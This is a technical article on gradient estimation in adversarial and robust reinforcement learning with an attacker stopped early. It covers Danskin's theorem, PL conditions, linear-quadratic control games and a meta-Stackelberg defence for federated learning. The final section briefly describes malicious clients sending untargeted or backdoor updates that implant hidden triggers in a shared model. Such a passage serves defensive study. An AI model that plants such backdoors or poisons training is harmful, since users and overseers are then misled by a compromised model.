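# Estimating the worst-case value gradient with an attacker stopped after finitely many steps

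## The worst-case value, its gradient, and an attacker stopped early

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its parameters, written θ, are the network's weights. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it collects or, with the sign reversed, the average total cost it incurs. A *policy gradient* is the derivative of that value with respect to θ. A common way to estimate it is to run the policy many times, take the derivative of the log-probability of each action taken, and weight it by the cost that followed. Training repeatedly moves θ a small step against the gradient of the cost.

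Adversarial and robust reinforcement learning add an opponent. The *defender* chooses θ. The *attacker* chooses a second set of parameters, φ, which might describe forces on a robot, false sensor readings or a change in how the environment reacts. Write J(θ, φ) for the defender's expected cost when the two meet. The defender wants J small and the attacker wants it large, so the game is zero-sum. A defender who prepares for the worst cares about the *worst-case value*

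V(θ) = max over φ of J(θ, φ),

which is the cost of θ against an attacker who responds to it as harmfully as the constraints permit.

To lower V by gradient steps, the defender needs ∇V, which is defined for an attacker who has finished optimising. Attackers in training rarely finish. The usual procedure has two loops. In the inner loop, the attacker takes N gradient steps against a fixed θ and reaches a point φ_N. In the outer loop, the defender takes one step along −∇_θJ(θ, φ_N), where ∇_θJ(θ, φ_N) is the partial gradient in θ at that point. The *gradient error* is the distance between ∇_θJ(θ, φ_N) and ∇V(θ). Under conditions that some problems meet but many do not, this error has a bound that shrinks geometrically with N.

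### Danskin's theorem

The link between the two gradients is a classical result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem. Suppose that the available attacks form a compact set (in finite dimensions, a closed and bounded one) which does not itself depend on θ, that J is differentiable in θ for every attack, and that ∇_θJ is continuous in θ and φ together. Then V has a slope in every direction. Wherever a single attack φ* attains the maximum, V is differentiable and

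∇V(θ) = ∇_θJ(θ, φ*).

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this theorem the standard justification for training image classifiers on attacked images. When several attacks tie for worst, as can happen in robust Markov decision processes, V may have a kink and no gradient at that point.

The right-hand side treats φ* as a constant, which looks wrong at first, because φ* moves when θ moves. Writing V(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)) and applying the chain rule gives

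∇V = ∇_θJ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φJ.

Here ∇_φJ multiplies the derivative of the attacker's response. ∇_φJ is zero at an unconstrained maximum, so this term vanishes, and a small change in φ from that maximum changes J only to second order.

An attacker on the boundary of the allowed set can have a nonzero gradient, and the theorem still holds. A different argument covers that case. Move θ to θ + h and let φ′ be the worst attack there. The old attack φ* remains available at θ + h, and φ′ was already available at θ, so

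J(θ + h, φ*) − J(θ, φ*) ≤ V(θ + h) − V(θ) ≤ J(θ + h, φ′) − J(θ, φ′).

By compactness and uniqueness, φ′ approaches φ* as h shrinks, and both outer differences equal ∇_θJ(θ, φ*)·h to first order. The argument doesn't require the attacker's response to be differentiable in θ.

Both arguments fail when the attacker and defender have different objectives. Suppose the attacker maximises some other function K(θ, φ), say harm minus a penalty for getting caught, and let φ*(θ) be the maximiser of K. The defender's cost is still J(θ, φ*(θ)), and the chain rule still gives two terms for its gradient. But φ* makes ∇_φK zero and generally not ∇_φJ, so the second term remains and the defender needs dφ*/dθ to compute it. Differentiating ∇_φK = 0 with respect to θ gives dφ*/dθ = −(∇²_φφK)⁻¹∇²_φθK, provided that ∇²_φφK is invertible.

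A one-dimensional example makes the difference concrete. Take

J(θ, φ) = θφ − φ²/2,

with θ and φ single numbers. Completing the square gives J = θ²/2 − (θ − φ)²/2, so the worst attack is φ = θ, the worst-case value is V = θ²/2, and ∇V = θ. The partial gradient ∇_θJ is simply φ, which equals θ at the worst attack, as Danskin's theorem requires. (This is the simplest member of a family of completed squares in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026).) Now let the attacker find large attacks twice as expensive and maximise K = θφ − φ² instead. Its response is φ = θ/2, the defender's cost becomes 3θ²/8, and the true slope is 3θ/4. The partial gradient at the response is only θ/2. The missing θ/4, a third of the whole, is the response term.

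### Conditions on the attacker's problem

Danskin's theorem requires the exact maximiser, which an attacker stopped after N steps does not have. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own networks, and also that common network units such as ReLU make the loss non-differentiable at some points. They instead shrink the attack set until the local maximum found is the best attack in it, and apply the theorem there. This is correct, but the resulting guarantee covers only an attacker confined to the smaller set and does not cover V itself.

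A statement about V needs assumptions about how J behaves in φ. Two of these concern smoothness: the constant L12 bounds how fast the defender's gradient ∇_θJ changes with φ, and L22 bounds how fast the attacker's gradient ∇_φJ changes with φ. Smoothness alone does not guarantee that gradient ascent reaches the maximum, so the attacker's problem also needs an assumption about the shape of J in φ. The usual one is *strong concavity* with constant μ > 0, which means that J curves downward in φ at least as fast as a quadratic with curvature μ and therefore has exactly one maximiser.

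A weaker assumption does nearly as well. The *Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition* requires that at every φ

½‖∇_φJ(θ, φ)‖² ≥ μ (V(θ) − J(θ, φ)),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The bracket on the right is the *value gap*, the harm that the attacker has still left undone. So long as any harm remains, the attacker's gradient must be large enough to show it, and a point with zero gradient must be a global maximum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, showed that strong convexity (the mirror image, for minimisation) implies PL with the same μ, and that PL is strictly more general. Their example x² + 3 sin²x has stretches that curve the wrong way and still satisfies the condition, with μ = 1/32. PL also permits many maximisers.

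*Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) proved that under PL with an unconstrained attacker, Danskin's formula holds even when there are many maximisers. When θ changes slightly, each old maximiser has a new one within L12/μ times the size of the change. In a first-order expansion of J, the attacker's move from the old maximiser to the new one is multiplied by ∇_φJ at the old one, which is zero. The gradient of V is therefore ∇_θJ at whichever maximiser one started from, so all maximisers at θ must share the same θ-gradient. The same argument shows that ∇V is Lipschitz with constant L = L11 + L12²/μ, where L11 bounds how fast ∇_θJ changes with θ.

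The word "unconstrained" matters because many attackers work within a budget. *Semi-infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction. It treats the maximum as smooth, and gradient ascent as a way to approximate it, when the inner problem is strongly concave, or when it satisfies PL and has no constraint. With a constraint, the gradient at the best allowed point need not be zero, and the PL inequality as written loses its connection to optimality.

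Whether a trained attacker meets the PL condition is harder to establish. Nouiehed and colleagues cite proofs of PL for heavily over-parameterised deep networks and for control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Karimi and colleagues warn that typical deep feed-forward networks have stationary points that are not optimal, so PL cannot hold globally for them. This warning probably describes an attacker whose policy is an ordinary neural network better than the proofs do. PL may still hold in the region where the attacker ends up, but then the analysis applies only once the attacker enters that region.

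Concavity alone does not guarantee that V is smooth. For example, J = (2φ − 1)θ with φ between 0 and 1 is linear in φ, but V = |θ| has a kink at zero. Nouiehed and colleagues subtract a small quadratic penalty (λ/2)‖φ − φ̄‖² from the attacker's objective, which makes it strongly concave with constant λ. L then contains L12²/λ, so a weaker penalty makes V less smooth. The number of gradient evaluations needed to reach accuracy ε grows roughly as ε^(−3.5), compared with ε^(−2) under PL. They tested the penalty on a classifier for three kinds of clothing, with an "attacker" that shifts weight towards the kind the classifier gets wrong most. When trained on small batches, the classifier got about 734 of 1,000 test images in the worst category right with the penalty and 712 without it, averaged over 50 runs. With full gradients the difference was smaller, at 756 against 750.

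### From attacker steps to gradient error

Let the attacker run gradient ascent with exact gradients and step size 1/L22. The error then passes to the defender in three stages.

The value gap comes first. By smoothness, each attacker step raises J by at least ‖∇_φJ‖²/(2·L22). By PL, ‖∇_φJ‖² is at least 2μ times the current gap, so each step closes at least a fraction μ/L22 of it. With ρ = 1 − μ/L22 and a starting gap Δ,

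V(θ) − J(θ, φ_N) ≤ ρᴺ Δ.

This is the short proof that Karimi and colleagues give, turned upside down for an attacker who maximises. It uses no concavity.

A small gap then implies that a maximiser is near. PL forces J to fall away from its set of maximisers at least quadratically, so that the gap is at least (μ/2) times the squared distance. Hence

distance to the nearest maximiser ≤ √(2·gap/μ).

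And since every maximiser gives the true gradient, and ∇_θJ changes by at most L12 per unit of movement in φ,

gradient error ≤ L12 · distance ≤ L12 · √(2Δ/μ) · ρ^(N/2).

Published versions of this chain contain a wrong constant. The appendix of Karimi and colleagues omits a factor of ½ from the derivative of a square root, which gives the inequality gap ≥ 2μ·distance², four times too strong. Nouiehed and colleagues repeat the error, as do Sanjabi, Razaviyayn and Lee (2018) in *Solving Non-Convex Non-Concave Min-Max Games Under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. The quadratic example contradicts the printed inequality, since μ = 1 there and the gap is half the squared distance, but the inequality requires at least twice the squared distance. The formulas above use the corrected constant.

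To bring the gradient error below a target ε, it suffices to take

N ≥ ln(2·L12²·Δ/(μ·ε²)) / ln(1/ρ).

Sanjabi and colleagues solved the chain this way for a target of ε/4. Correcting their constant adds ln 2/ln(1/ρ) steps to their count but does not change how it scales. Because ln(1/ρ) is at least μ/L22, a simpler sufficient number of steps is L22/μ times the same logarithm.

The number of steps the attacker needs depends mainly on the ratio L22/μ. The steepest curvature in the attacker's problem limits its step size, since a longer step could overshoot, and the constant μ limits how much each step achieves. When L22 and μ are close, a few steps are enough. When the problem has one very steep direction and one nearly flat one, progress along the flat direction is slow because the steep one keeps the steps short. Cutting the bound on the gradient error tenfold takes 7 steps if L22/μ is 2,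 44 if it is 10, and 459 if it is 100. Everything else, including the quality of the starting point and the sensitivity L12, appears inside the logarithm and so has less effect on the step count. If L12 is zero, the attack has no influence on the defender's gradient, so no steps are needed.

The attacker's starting gap can stay small from one round to the next if the attacker starts from its last φ (a *warm start*) and the defender takes short steps. Under the corrected bound, a change in θ moves the nearest worst attack by at most L12/μ times the size of that change, so short steps keep the new maximum close to the last φ.

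In practice nobody observes the value gap, because that would require knowing V. The attacker's own gradient is easier to come by. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, treated the stopped attacker as a source of inexact gradients for the defender and bounded the error by way of that quantity. Under strong concavity the distance to the maximiser is at most ‖∇_φJ‖/μ, and so

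gradient error ≤ L12 · ‖∇_φJ(θ, φ_N)‖/μ.

(Their lemma assumes the mean squared attacker gradient is at most δ, but its bound uses δ where it should use √δ.) The inequality also holds under PL, which follows from combining the PL condition with quadratic growth. It still requires L12 and μ, which we can usually only guess.

All of this assumes that the attacker follows exact gradients. Sampling noise, which affects any attacker trained by policy gradient, adds error, and so do computational shortcuts. Seidman and colleagues analysed an attack on image classifiers that makes one full backward pass through the network, then takes n updates that save computation by reusing the derivatives of the later layers. Their error bound has one term that decays as (1 − μ/L22) raised to the total number of updates, and another that grows as (n − 1)² because the reused derivatives become out of date. More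 attacker steps therefore help only while their directions are accurate enough, and on handwritten digits the trained classifier's accuracy under attack fell quickly once n passed a certain point.

The gradient here is also the partial gradient with respect to θ, with φ_N held fixed. Backpropagating through the attacker's N steps gives a different gradient because it treats φ_N as a function of θ.

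### What makes the estimate usable

A defender does not need ∇V exactly. The estimate is g = ∇_θJ(θ, φ_N), and its error e is the length of g − ∇V. There are two useful standards for g.

The weaker is that a step against g should go downhill on V. The inner product of g with the true gradient satisfies

g·∇V ≥ ‖∇V‖ (‖∇V‖ − e),

which is positive whenever e < ‖∇V‖. An error smaller than the true gradient therefore guarantees that V falls, provided the defender's step is short enough. How short, and by how much V falls, this condition leaves open.

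The stronger standard fixes the step size and asks for a definite amount of progress. If V has smoothness constant L and the defender moves to θ − g/L, then

V(θ) − V(θ − g/L) ≥ (‖∇V‖² − e²)/(2L).

Sanjabi and colleagues give the derivation, which is one line of algebra. Smoothness bounds the new value by V − ∇V·g/L + ‖g‖²/(2L), and the last two terms combine into (e² − ‖∇V‖²)/(2L). Because the error is squared, an estimate that is off by half the length of the true gradient still guarantees three quarters of the decrease that the exact gradient would.

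A few attacker steps can therefore be enough early in training, when ∇V is large, but too few later on. As the defender nears a stationary point of V, the true gradient shrinks, and if the error e does not shrink with it, the guarantee no longer holds once ‖∇V‖ falls to e. The closer to stationary the defender wants to get, the more accurate the attacker has to be. Sanjabi and colleagues keep the error below ε/4 in every round and show that after 18LΔ_V/ε² rounds, where Δ_V is the starting value of V minus its minimum, at least one round has had ‖∇V‖ below 5ε/12. The total number of attacker gradients grows as ε^(−2)·log(1/ε), which is the order of growth for ordinary gradient descent on a smooth function multiplied by a logarithmic factor from the inner loop.

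Neither e nor ‖∇V‖ is known, but a sufficient condition for e < ‖∇V‖ needs only the estimate g and an upper bound B on its error e. If B < ‖g‖/2, then ‖∇V‖ ≥ ‖g‖ − B > B ≥ e, so the estimate gives a descent direction. In theory, the attacker can therefore stop once B = L12·‖∇_φJ‖/μ falls below ‖g‖/2.

### The quadratic example in numbers

In the earlier example, J = θφ − φ²/2, setting θ = 1 gives V = 0.5 and a true gradient of 1. The attacker starts at φ = 0 with step size 0.5. Its gradient is 1 − φ, so each step covers half the remaining distance to the worst attack at φ = 1. The constant L is 1 for V = θ²/2. The last column shows how much V falls when the defender takes one step of size 1 using the estimated gradient.

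| Attacker steps N | φ, which is also the gradient estimate | Gradient error | Value gap | Fall in V after one defender step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| no limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With no attacker steps, the estimate is zero and the defender learns nothing. After one step, the error is half the true gradient, and the defender already gets three quarters of the attainable fall. The falls in the table equal (‖∇V‖² − e²)/(2L) exactly because V is quadratic. The stopping rule is more cautious than necessary here. After one step, B is 0.5, which is more than half the estimate (0.25), so the rule requires another step. It is satisfied after two steps, when B is 0.25 and half the estimate is 0.375.

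The general bound is also conservative. The attacker's curvature is exactly 1, but an attacker who knew only that L22 was at most 2 would choose a step of 0.5. That gives ρ = ½, and the formula for N then requires six steps to reach an error of 0.125. The attacker needs only three, because the gap shrinks by a factor of four per step. The formula therefore overcounts by a factor of two on this benign problem, and there is no reason to expect the same factor on others.

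The value gap also shrinks faster than the gradient error, because the gap is quadratic in the distance to the worst attack and the error is linear in it. If the attacker stops at φ = 0.9, the value gap is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, or one per cent of V, and the attack would appear finished on a plot of its progress. The gradient error is still 0.1, or ten per cent of the true gradient. To halve that error, the attacker has to cut the value gap to a quarter of its size.

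This matters for reading experiments, which nearly always report values. Mądry and colleagues ran their image attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that the attacker's problem is tractable, and their classifiers' loss under attack did fall steadily in training. But the attacks they found were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Under PL this spread would be harmless, because all maximisers share one θ-gradient. Without PL, attacks with equal loss may have different θ-gradients, and the clustering of the losses doesn't rule this out. The values had not quite settled either. The classifier they trained on small colour photographs against a 7-step attack classified 50.0% of test images correctly under that attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one.

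## A controller against a disturbance: an example solved in closed form

In linear-quadratic games, unlike in most games, one can compute V and so measure the error caused by stopping the attacker. The state changes linearly with the inputs of two players, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the inputs. A controller tries to hold the state near zero at low cost while a disturbance pushes it away. Engineers use these games to design controllers that tolerate errors in their models. When the state is one-dimensional, each quantity in the chain of errors from attacker to defender has a formula. The example below does not come from the literature, and its figures follow from the formulas given.

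### The scalar game

The state x moves to

x′ = 0.9x + u + w,

where the controller plays u = −kx and the disturbance plays w = lx. The number k takes the place of θ and l the place of φ. Each time step costs x² + u² − 5w², so the attacker pays for its own effort. The state starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by the closed-loop factor a = 0.9 − k + l. If a lies between −1 and 1 the state dies away, and summing a geometric series gives

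J(k, l) = (1 + k² − 5l²) / (1 − a²).

The two partial derivatives are

∂J/∂k = 2k/(1 − a²) − 2a(1 + k² − 5l²)/(1 − a²)²,

∂J/∂l = −10l/(1 − a²) + 2a(1 + k² − 5l²)/(1 − a²)².

To find the worst-case value, let p be the worst-case cost from x = 1. After one step the same game starts again from x′, where it costs p times x′ squared. Hence

p = 1 + k² + max over l of [p(0.9 − k + l)² − 5l²].

For p below 5 the bracket is concave in l and peaks at l = p(0.9 − k)/(5 − p). Putting this back in gives a quadratic equation,

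p² − (6 + k² − 5(0.9 − k)²)p + 5(1 + k²) = 0,

and V(k) is its smaller root, for those k that have a finite worst case at all.

At k = 0.6 the equation is p² − 5.91p + 6.8 = 0. The worst-case value is about 1.565 and the worst disturbance is l ≈ 0.137. Differentiating the root with respect to k gives a true gradient of about −0.206. The partial derivative ∂J/∂k at l = 0.137 has the same value, as Danskin's theorem implies. Because the gradient is negative, the controller should raise k.

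### A wrong sign after two attacker steps

Suppose that the attacker starts from l = 0 and climbs ∂J/∂l with step size 0.05.

| Attacker steps N | Disturbance l | Value gap, as a share of V | Gradient estimate | Gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5% | +0.333 | 0.539 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 1.9% | +0.145 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.8% | +0.015 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.3% | −0.071 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.1% | −0.126 | 0.080 |
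| no limit | 0.137 | 0 | −0.206 | 0 |

If the defender stops the attacker before its third step, the estimated gradient points the wrong way, so the defender lowers k and increases the worst-case cost. This happens even after two steps, when the attacker already inflicts more than 99% of the worst-case cost. The third step is also the first at which the gradient error is smaller than the length of the true gradient.

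The sign is wrong because the ordinary problem and the worst-case problem have different solutions. With no disturbance, the cost is lowest at k ≈ 0.538. Against the worst disturbance, the best controller is exactly k = 0.625, where l = 0.125 and V = 1.5625. Between these two values of k, descending the ordinary gradient weakens the controller, while descending the worst-case gradient strengthens it. An attacker near l = 0 gives nearly the ordinary gradient. Outside the interval, the two gradients have the same sign, so even zero attacker steps give the right direction, though not the right magnitude.

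Inside it, the attacker needs more steps as k approaches 0.625. At k = 0.62 the true gradient is only −0.039, and the same attacker needs six steps to get the sign right.

Stopping the attacker early does only modest damage in this example. If the attacker restarts from l = 0 in every round and always takes two steps, the controller settles at k ≈ 0.598, where V is 0.2% above its minimum. With no attacker steps, it settles at k ≈ 0.538, where V is 2.2% above its minimum. A warm start would remove the bias, since the pair can then settle only where the attacker's gradient is also zero. A better step size would also help. The curvature of the attacker's objective at its maximum is about 8.5, and a single step of size 1/8.5 from l = 0 gives an estimate of −0.122. But choosing this step size requires knowing the curvature, which varies greatly from one controller to another.

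### Near the edge of stability

Without a disturbance, any k between −0.1 and 1.9 keeps the state from growing, but only some of these controllers have a finite worst case. With k = 0.3, the closed-loop factor is 0.6 + l, so the system approaches instability as l approaches 0.4. There the numerator of J is still positive (1.09 − 0.8 = 0.29) while the denominator goes to zero, so the cost grows without limit. With k = 0.6, the numerator turns negative before the system becomes unstable, so the attacker's penalty for destabilising it exceeds the gain. The worst case becomes finite above k ≈ 0.378, and a mirror-image condition sets an upper limit at k ≈ 1.201.

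As k falls towards 0.378, the constants that determine the attacker's progress get worse. The curvature column in the table below gives the smallest and largest curvature of J in l between the starting point and the worst disturbance. These serve as μ and L22 along the attacker's path. The step counts come from the general bound for an attacker with step size 1/L22.

| Controller k | Closed-loop factor under the worst disturbance | Attacker's curvature | Steps that cut the error bound tenfold | True gradient |
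|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 6.4 to 8.5 | 4 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 5.7 to 10.4 | 6 | −1.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 to 19.2 | 22 | −7.84 |
| 0.38 | 0.95 | 2.4 to 53.6 | 101 | −34.3 |

Most of the deterioration is in L22. When the closed-loop factor is close to 1, the state takes many steps to decay, and the effect of a small change in l accumulates over all of them. This appears in the formulas as powers of 1 − a² in the denominator. The largest curvature grows without bound as k approaches 0.378, so no single N gives the same accuracy for every controller in the range.

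No single step size works for every k either. The step of 0.05 that was too small at k = 0.6 is too large at k = 0.38. There the attacker gets close to the maximum in five steps, but more steps do not help because it then jumps back and forth across the maximum, roughly between l = 0.38 and l = 0.44. Meanwhile, the gradient estimate swings between about −17 and −47.

The value V is a poor indicator that k is near the edge of the permitted set. It stays finite, approaching 2.39 as k falls to 0.378, although its slope becomes infinite. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identifies this finite limit as the main difference from ordinary linear-quadratic control, where the cost goes to infinity at the edge and so acts as a barrier that keeps gradient descent inside the set. The robust problem has no such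 barrier, so a proof has to show by other means that the controller stays in the set.

### What the published theory guarantees

Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, proved that gradient methods can find the *Nash equilibrium* of such a game, the pair of policies where neither player gains by deviating alone. In the scalar game, the equilibrium is k = 0.625 and l = 0.125. The cost is in general neither convex in the controller nor concave in the disturbance, but under their conditions a stationary point is the equilibrium. For a suitable fixed disturbance, the controller's own problem satisfies a PL condition. However, these games lack the global smoothness that Sanjabi and colleagues assume alongside PL.

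Their method reverses the usual nesting by updating the controller in the inner loop and the disturbance in the outer one. This is legitimate because the two orders of play give the same value at equilibrium. They chose this order because they knew of no step size, or condition on the controller, that would keep the system stable if the controller were updated in the outer loop.

Projecting the outer loop's disturbance back onto a known set after each update can keep it safe. In the scalar game, 5l² must be below 1 by a fixed margin in that set, so l stays within about ±0.447. Every nonzero state then still has a positive cost for the controller, which gives the controller a reason to stabilise the system. If the first disturbance lies in the set, the inner loop converges at a linear (that is, geometric) rate. In the outer loop, the average squared length of a projected gradient falls as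 1/t after t rounds, with a linear rate near the equilibrium.

This is of limited help with a stopped attacker, because the outer-loop rates assume that the inner loop has converged. Zhang, Yang and Başar stop the inner loop after finitely many steps in a version that learns from samples, and they expect guarantees to carry over from the single-player problem. But the player they stop early is the controller, and its error enters the gradient of the disturbance.

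Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi removed the projection in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019), objecting that it requires knowing the safety margin in advance. One player leads with *natural gradient* steps, which rescale the plain gradient by the inverse of the accumulated squared state. The other follows with an exact best response from an oracle. Convergence to the equilibrium is again sublinear at first, but quadratic if the leader uses a quasi-Newton step. The leader must start from a policy to which the follower has a stabilising best response, and finding such a policy is not trivial in general.

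The usual version of Danskin's theorem also does not apply, because it assumes a fixed compact set of responses. In these games the stabilising responses form an open set that changes with the leader's policy. Bu and colleagues therefore use a variant that holds on any open set of leader policies that each have a unique best response.

They also warn that a finite cost does not prove stability. In the scalar game, for example, when k = 0.3 and l = √0.218 ≈ 0.467, the controller's cost and the attacker's penalty cancel at every step, so the total cost is exactly zero even though the state grows by 6.7% per step.

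### Loss of stability during alternating updates

The usual scheme in robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains the attacker for N_L steps against a fixed controller, then the controller for N_K steps against the fixed attacker, and repeats. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to linear-quadratic systems with exact gradients and found two ways in which it destabilises them. Both occur in one scalar system,

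x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, with stage cost x² + u² − 2.0736w²,

where u = −Kx and w = −Lx. The equilibrium is at K ≈ −5.50 and L ≈ 0.88.

A bad starting point is enough to cause the first failure. The controller K = −4.6 stabilises the system when there is no disturbance, with a closed-loop factor of 0.63. But an attacker that starts from L = 0 and improves against this controller goes straight into the unstable region, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. The attacker's problem has no solution, just as at k = 0.3 in the earlier game.

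Zhang, Hu and Başar therefore require the first controller to be *robustly stabilising*. One form of the condition uses the H∞ norm, which is the greatest factor by which a stable system can amplify a disturbance, here with the disturbance, the state and the control all weighted as in the cost. The norm must be below 1. In the game with k and l the condition is

√(1 + k²) / (√5 (1 − |0.9 − k|)) < 1,

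which gives the same limits, 0.378 and 1.201, as the argument from the numerator of J. For the system with K and L, the corresponding norm is about 1.33 at K = −4.6 and about 0.95 at K = −6.6.

The second failure starts from the acceptable controller, K = −6.6, with N_L = N_K = 100. The attacker converges to its exact best response, L ≈ −2.56. When the controller then trains against this fixed attacker, it drives the system unstable. At L = −2.56, the attacker's penalty subtracts about 13.6 per unit of squared state from the cost, while the state itself adds only 1. A weak enough controller therefore makes the net cost negative, and it can push that cost towards minus infinity by letting the state decay ever more slowly. Gradient descent moves K from −6.6 past the equilibrium at −5.50 to the edge of stability near −2.92.

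An inaccurate initial gradient cannot explain this, because at K = −6.6 the attacker has found the worst attack and the controller's gradient is exactly the gradient of V. But Danskin's theorem guarantees this equality only at that point. Once the controller moves, the old attack is no longer the worst one, so a hundred steps against it minimise a function other than V. More attacker steps improve the gradient at the start of the controller's turn, but they don't make it safe for the controller to take many steps against the same attack.

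The remedy is to solve for the attacker exactly in each round and then let the controller take one natural gradient step. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that if the first controller is robustly stabilising, every later one is too, and the method converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The step size has an explicit upper limit that depends on the first controller. The inner loop, which solves for the attacker, also uses natural gradient steps and converges at a linear rate from any stabilising disturbance, such as L = 0.

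The choice between the plain and natural gradient matters near the edge. In the game with k and l, the natural gradient is the plain gradient multiplied by 1 − a². From k = 0.38, a plain gradient step of size 0.05 moves k to 2.09, where the system is unstable even without a disturbance. The longest natural gradient step that the theorem allows moves k to 0.72 and lowers V from 2.26 to 1.60.

The effect of taking finitely many attacker steps is much less settled. In their simulations, N_L = 1 worked well from robustly stabilising starts, and so did updating both players at once with the same step size. But they also report cases with a finite N_L greater than 1 where a good start did not lead to convergence, or where the controller left the robustly stabilising set. Results from bad starts were mixed. The theorem therefore covers an attacker who finishes optimising, while the only evidence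 for one stopped early is experimental and mixed. Stopping early even has an advantage where the worst case is infinite. At k = 0.3 in the earlier game, the gradient at l = 0 is −2.26, which is finite and moves the controller towards the safe range, whereas an attacker given enough steps would have destabilised the system first.

A starting controller that fails the condition can be repaired before the game begins. Zhang, Hu and Başar lower its H∞ norm by gradient descent, estimating the gradients from finite differences, until the norm is below 1. In their example, the descent started at K = −4.6 and brought the controller into the safe region, and alternating single steps then converged to the equilibrium. The method needs a way to evaluate the norm, and they leave to future work a proof that it always succeeds.

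Later papers extend the theory to learning from data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues study games with a fixed number of time steps and claim the first bounds on how many samples policy gradient methods need to solve them. They note that plain gradient steps can lose robustness even when the gradients are exact, and that sampling noise makes this worse. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies the convergence of actor-critic methods, which learn an estimate of the cost alongside the policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) is closer to the problem of a stopped attacker because it analyses a two-loop method that tolerates disturbances to the learning process itself. The error from an unfinished inner loop could be treated as one such disturbance if it is small enough.

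*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) lets the players learn unknown dynamics while they play. Over T time steps, the accumulated cost exceeds the equilibrium cost by an amount of order √T. This guarantee does not bound the gradient error.

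## Defending federated learning against a trained attacker

In the linear-quadratic games, the constants that govern the attacker's progress have formulas. When both policies are neural networks trained on sampled runs, nobody can compute those constants, so a guarantee has to assume them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) prove such a guarantee in *Meta Stackelberg Game* and apply their method to federated learning. Their central lemma is the error chain from the first section with sampling noise added.

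### The server, the clients and the simulation

In federated learning, many devices (the *clients*) train one shared model without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random subset of clients. Each client computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates into the next model. Because the server never sees the data, a malicious client can return any update. An *untargeted* attack is meant to make the model inaccurate in general. A *backdoor* attack is meant to make the model misclassify inputs that carry a hidden trigger, such as a small added pattern, while working normally on all other inputs.

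A server's standard defences are to shorten updates that are too long, to discard the extreme values of each coordinate before averaging (the *trimmed mean*), and to clip or remove suspicious neurons after training. Each defence needs a setting. For example, a tight limit on the length of updates blocks backdoors but slows learning. Li and colleagues let a policy choose the settings anew in every round. The policy takes the last two hidden layers of the shared model as input and outputs three numbers: the maximum length of an update, the fraction to trim, and the strength of the post-training defence. The attacker's policy takes the same input and outputs three numbers that determine the updates of all its malicious clients.

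Both policies train in a simulation before the real training. The server builds the simulation from one or two hundred real samples, a generative model that produces more like them, and ten simulated clients. Because the attack is unknown in advance, the server uses a list of *attack types* ξ, each of which fixes an objective, a method and its settings. The defender commits to a policy and the attacker of each type responds, which makes this a *Stackelberg game*, a game with a leader and a follower. An earlier version, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023), has the same structure.

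The server also keeps learning after deployment. It starts from the policy θ found in simulation and updates it with what it observes during the real attack, so θ should be good *after* an update. In the cost notation used here, J_ξ(θ, φ) is the defender's cost once it has adapted, and the worst-case value is an average with one maximum per type:

V(θ) = average over ξ of max over φ of J_ξ(θ, φ).

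### One round of the algorithm

Each round of *meta-Stackelberg learning* has five steps.

1. The defender samples K attack types from the list.
2. For each type, it plays θ against that type's current attack and takes one policy-gradient step of size η. The result is an adapted defence θ_ξ.
3. The attacker of that type takes N gradient steps against θ_ξ, which stays fixed.
4. The defender plays against the attack reached and estimates the gradient of its cost with respect to θ.
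5. The defender averages the K estimates and moves θ one step.

Steps 3 and 4 are the inner loop and the stopped-attacker gradient of the earlier sections. Step 2 is the addition from meta-learning.

### The assumptions

The first assumption is *strict competitiveness*. In terms of rewards, there are constants c < 0 and d such that in every state and for every pair of actions

defender's reward = c × (attacker's reward) + d.

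Such a game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, since multiplying the attacker's reward by |c| makes the two rewards add up to the constant d. Under this assumption, Danskin's formula applies, so the defender doesn't need to compute the response term from the first section.

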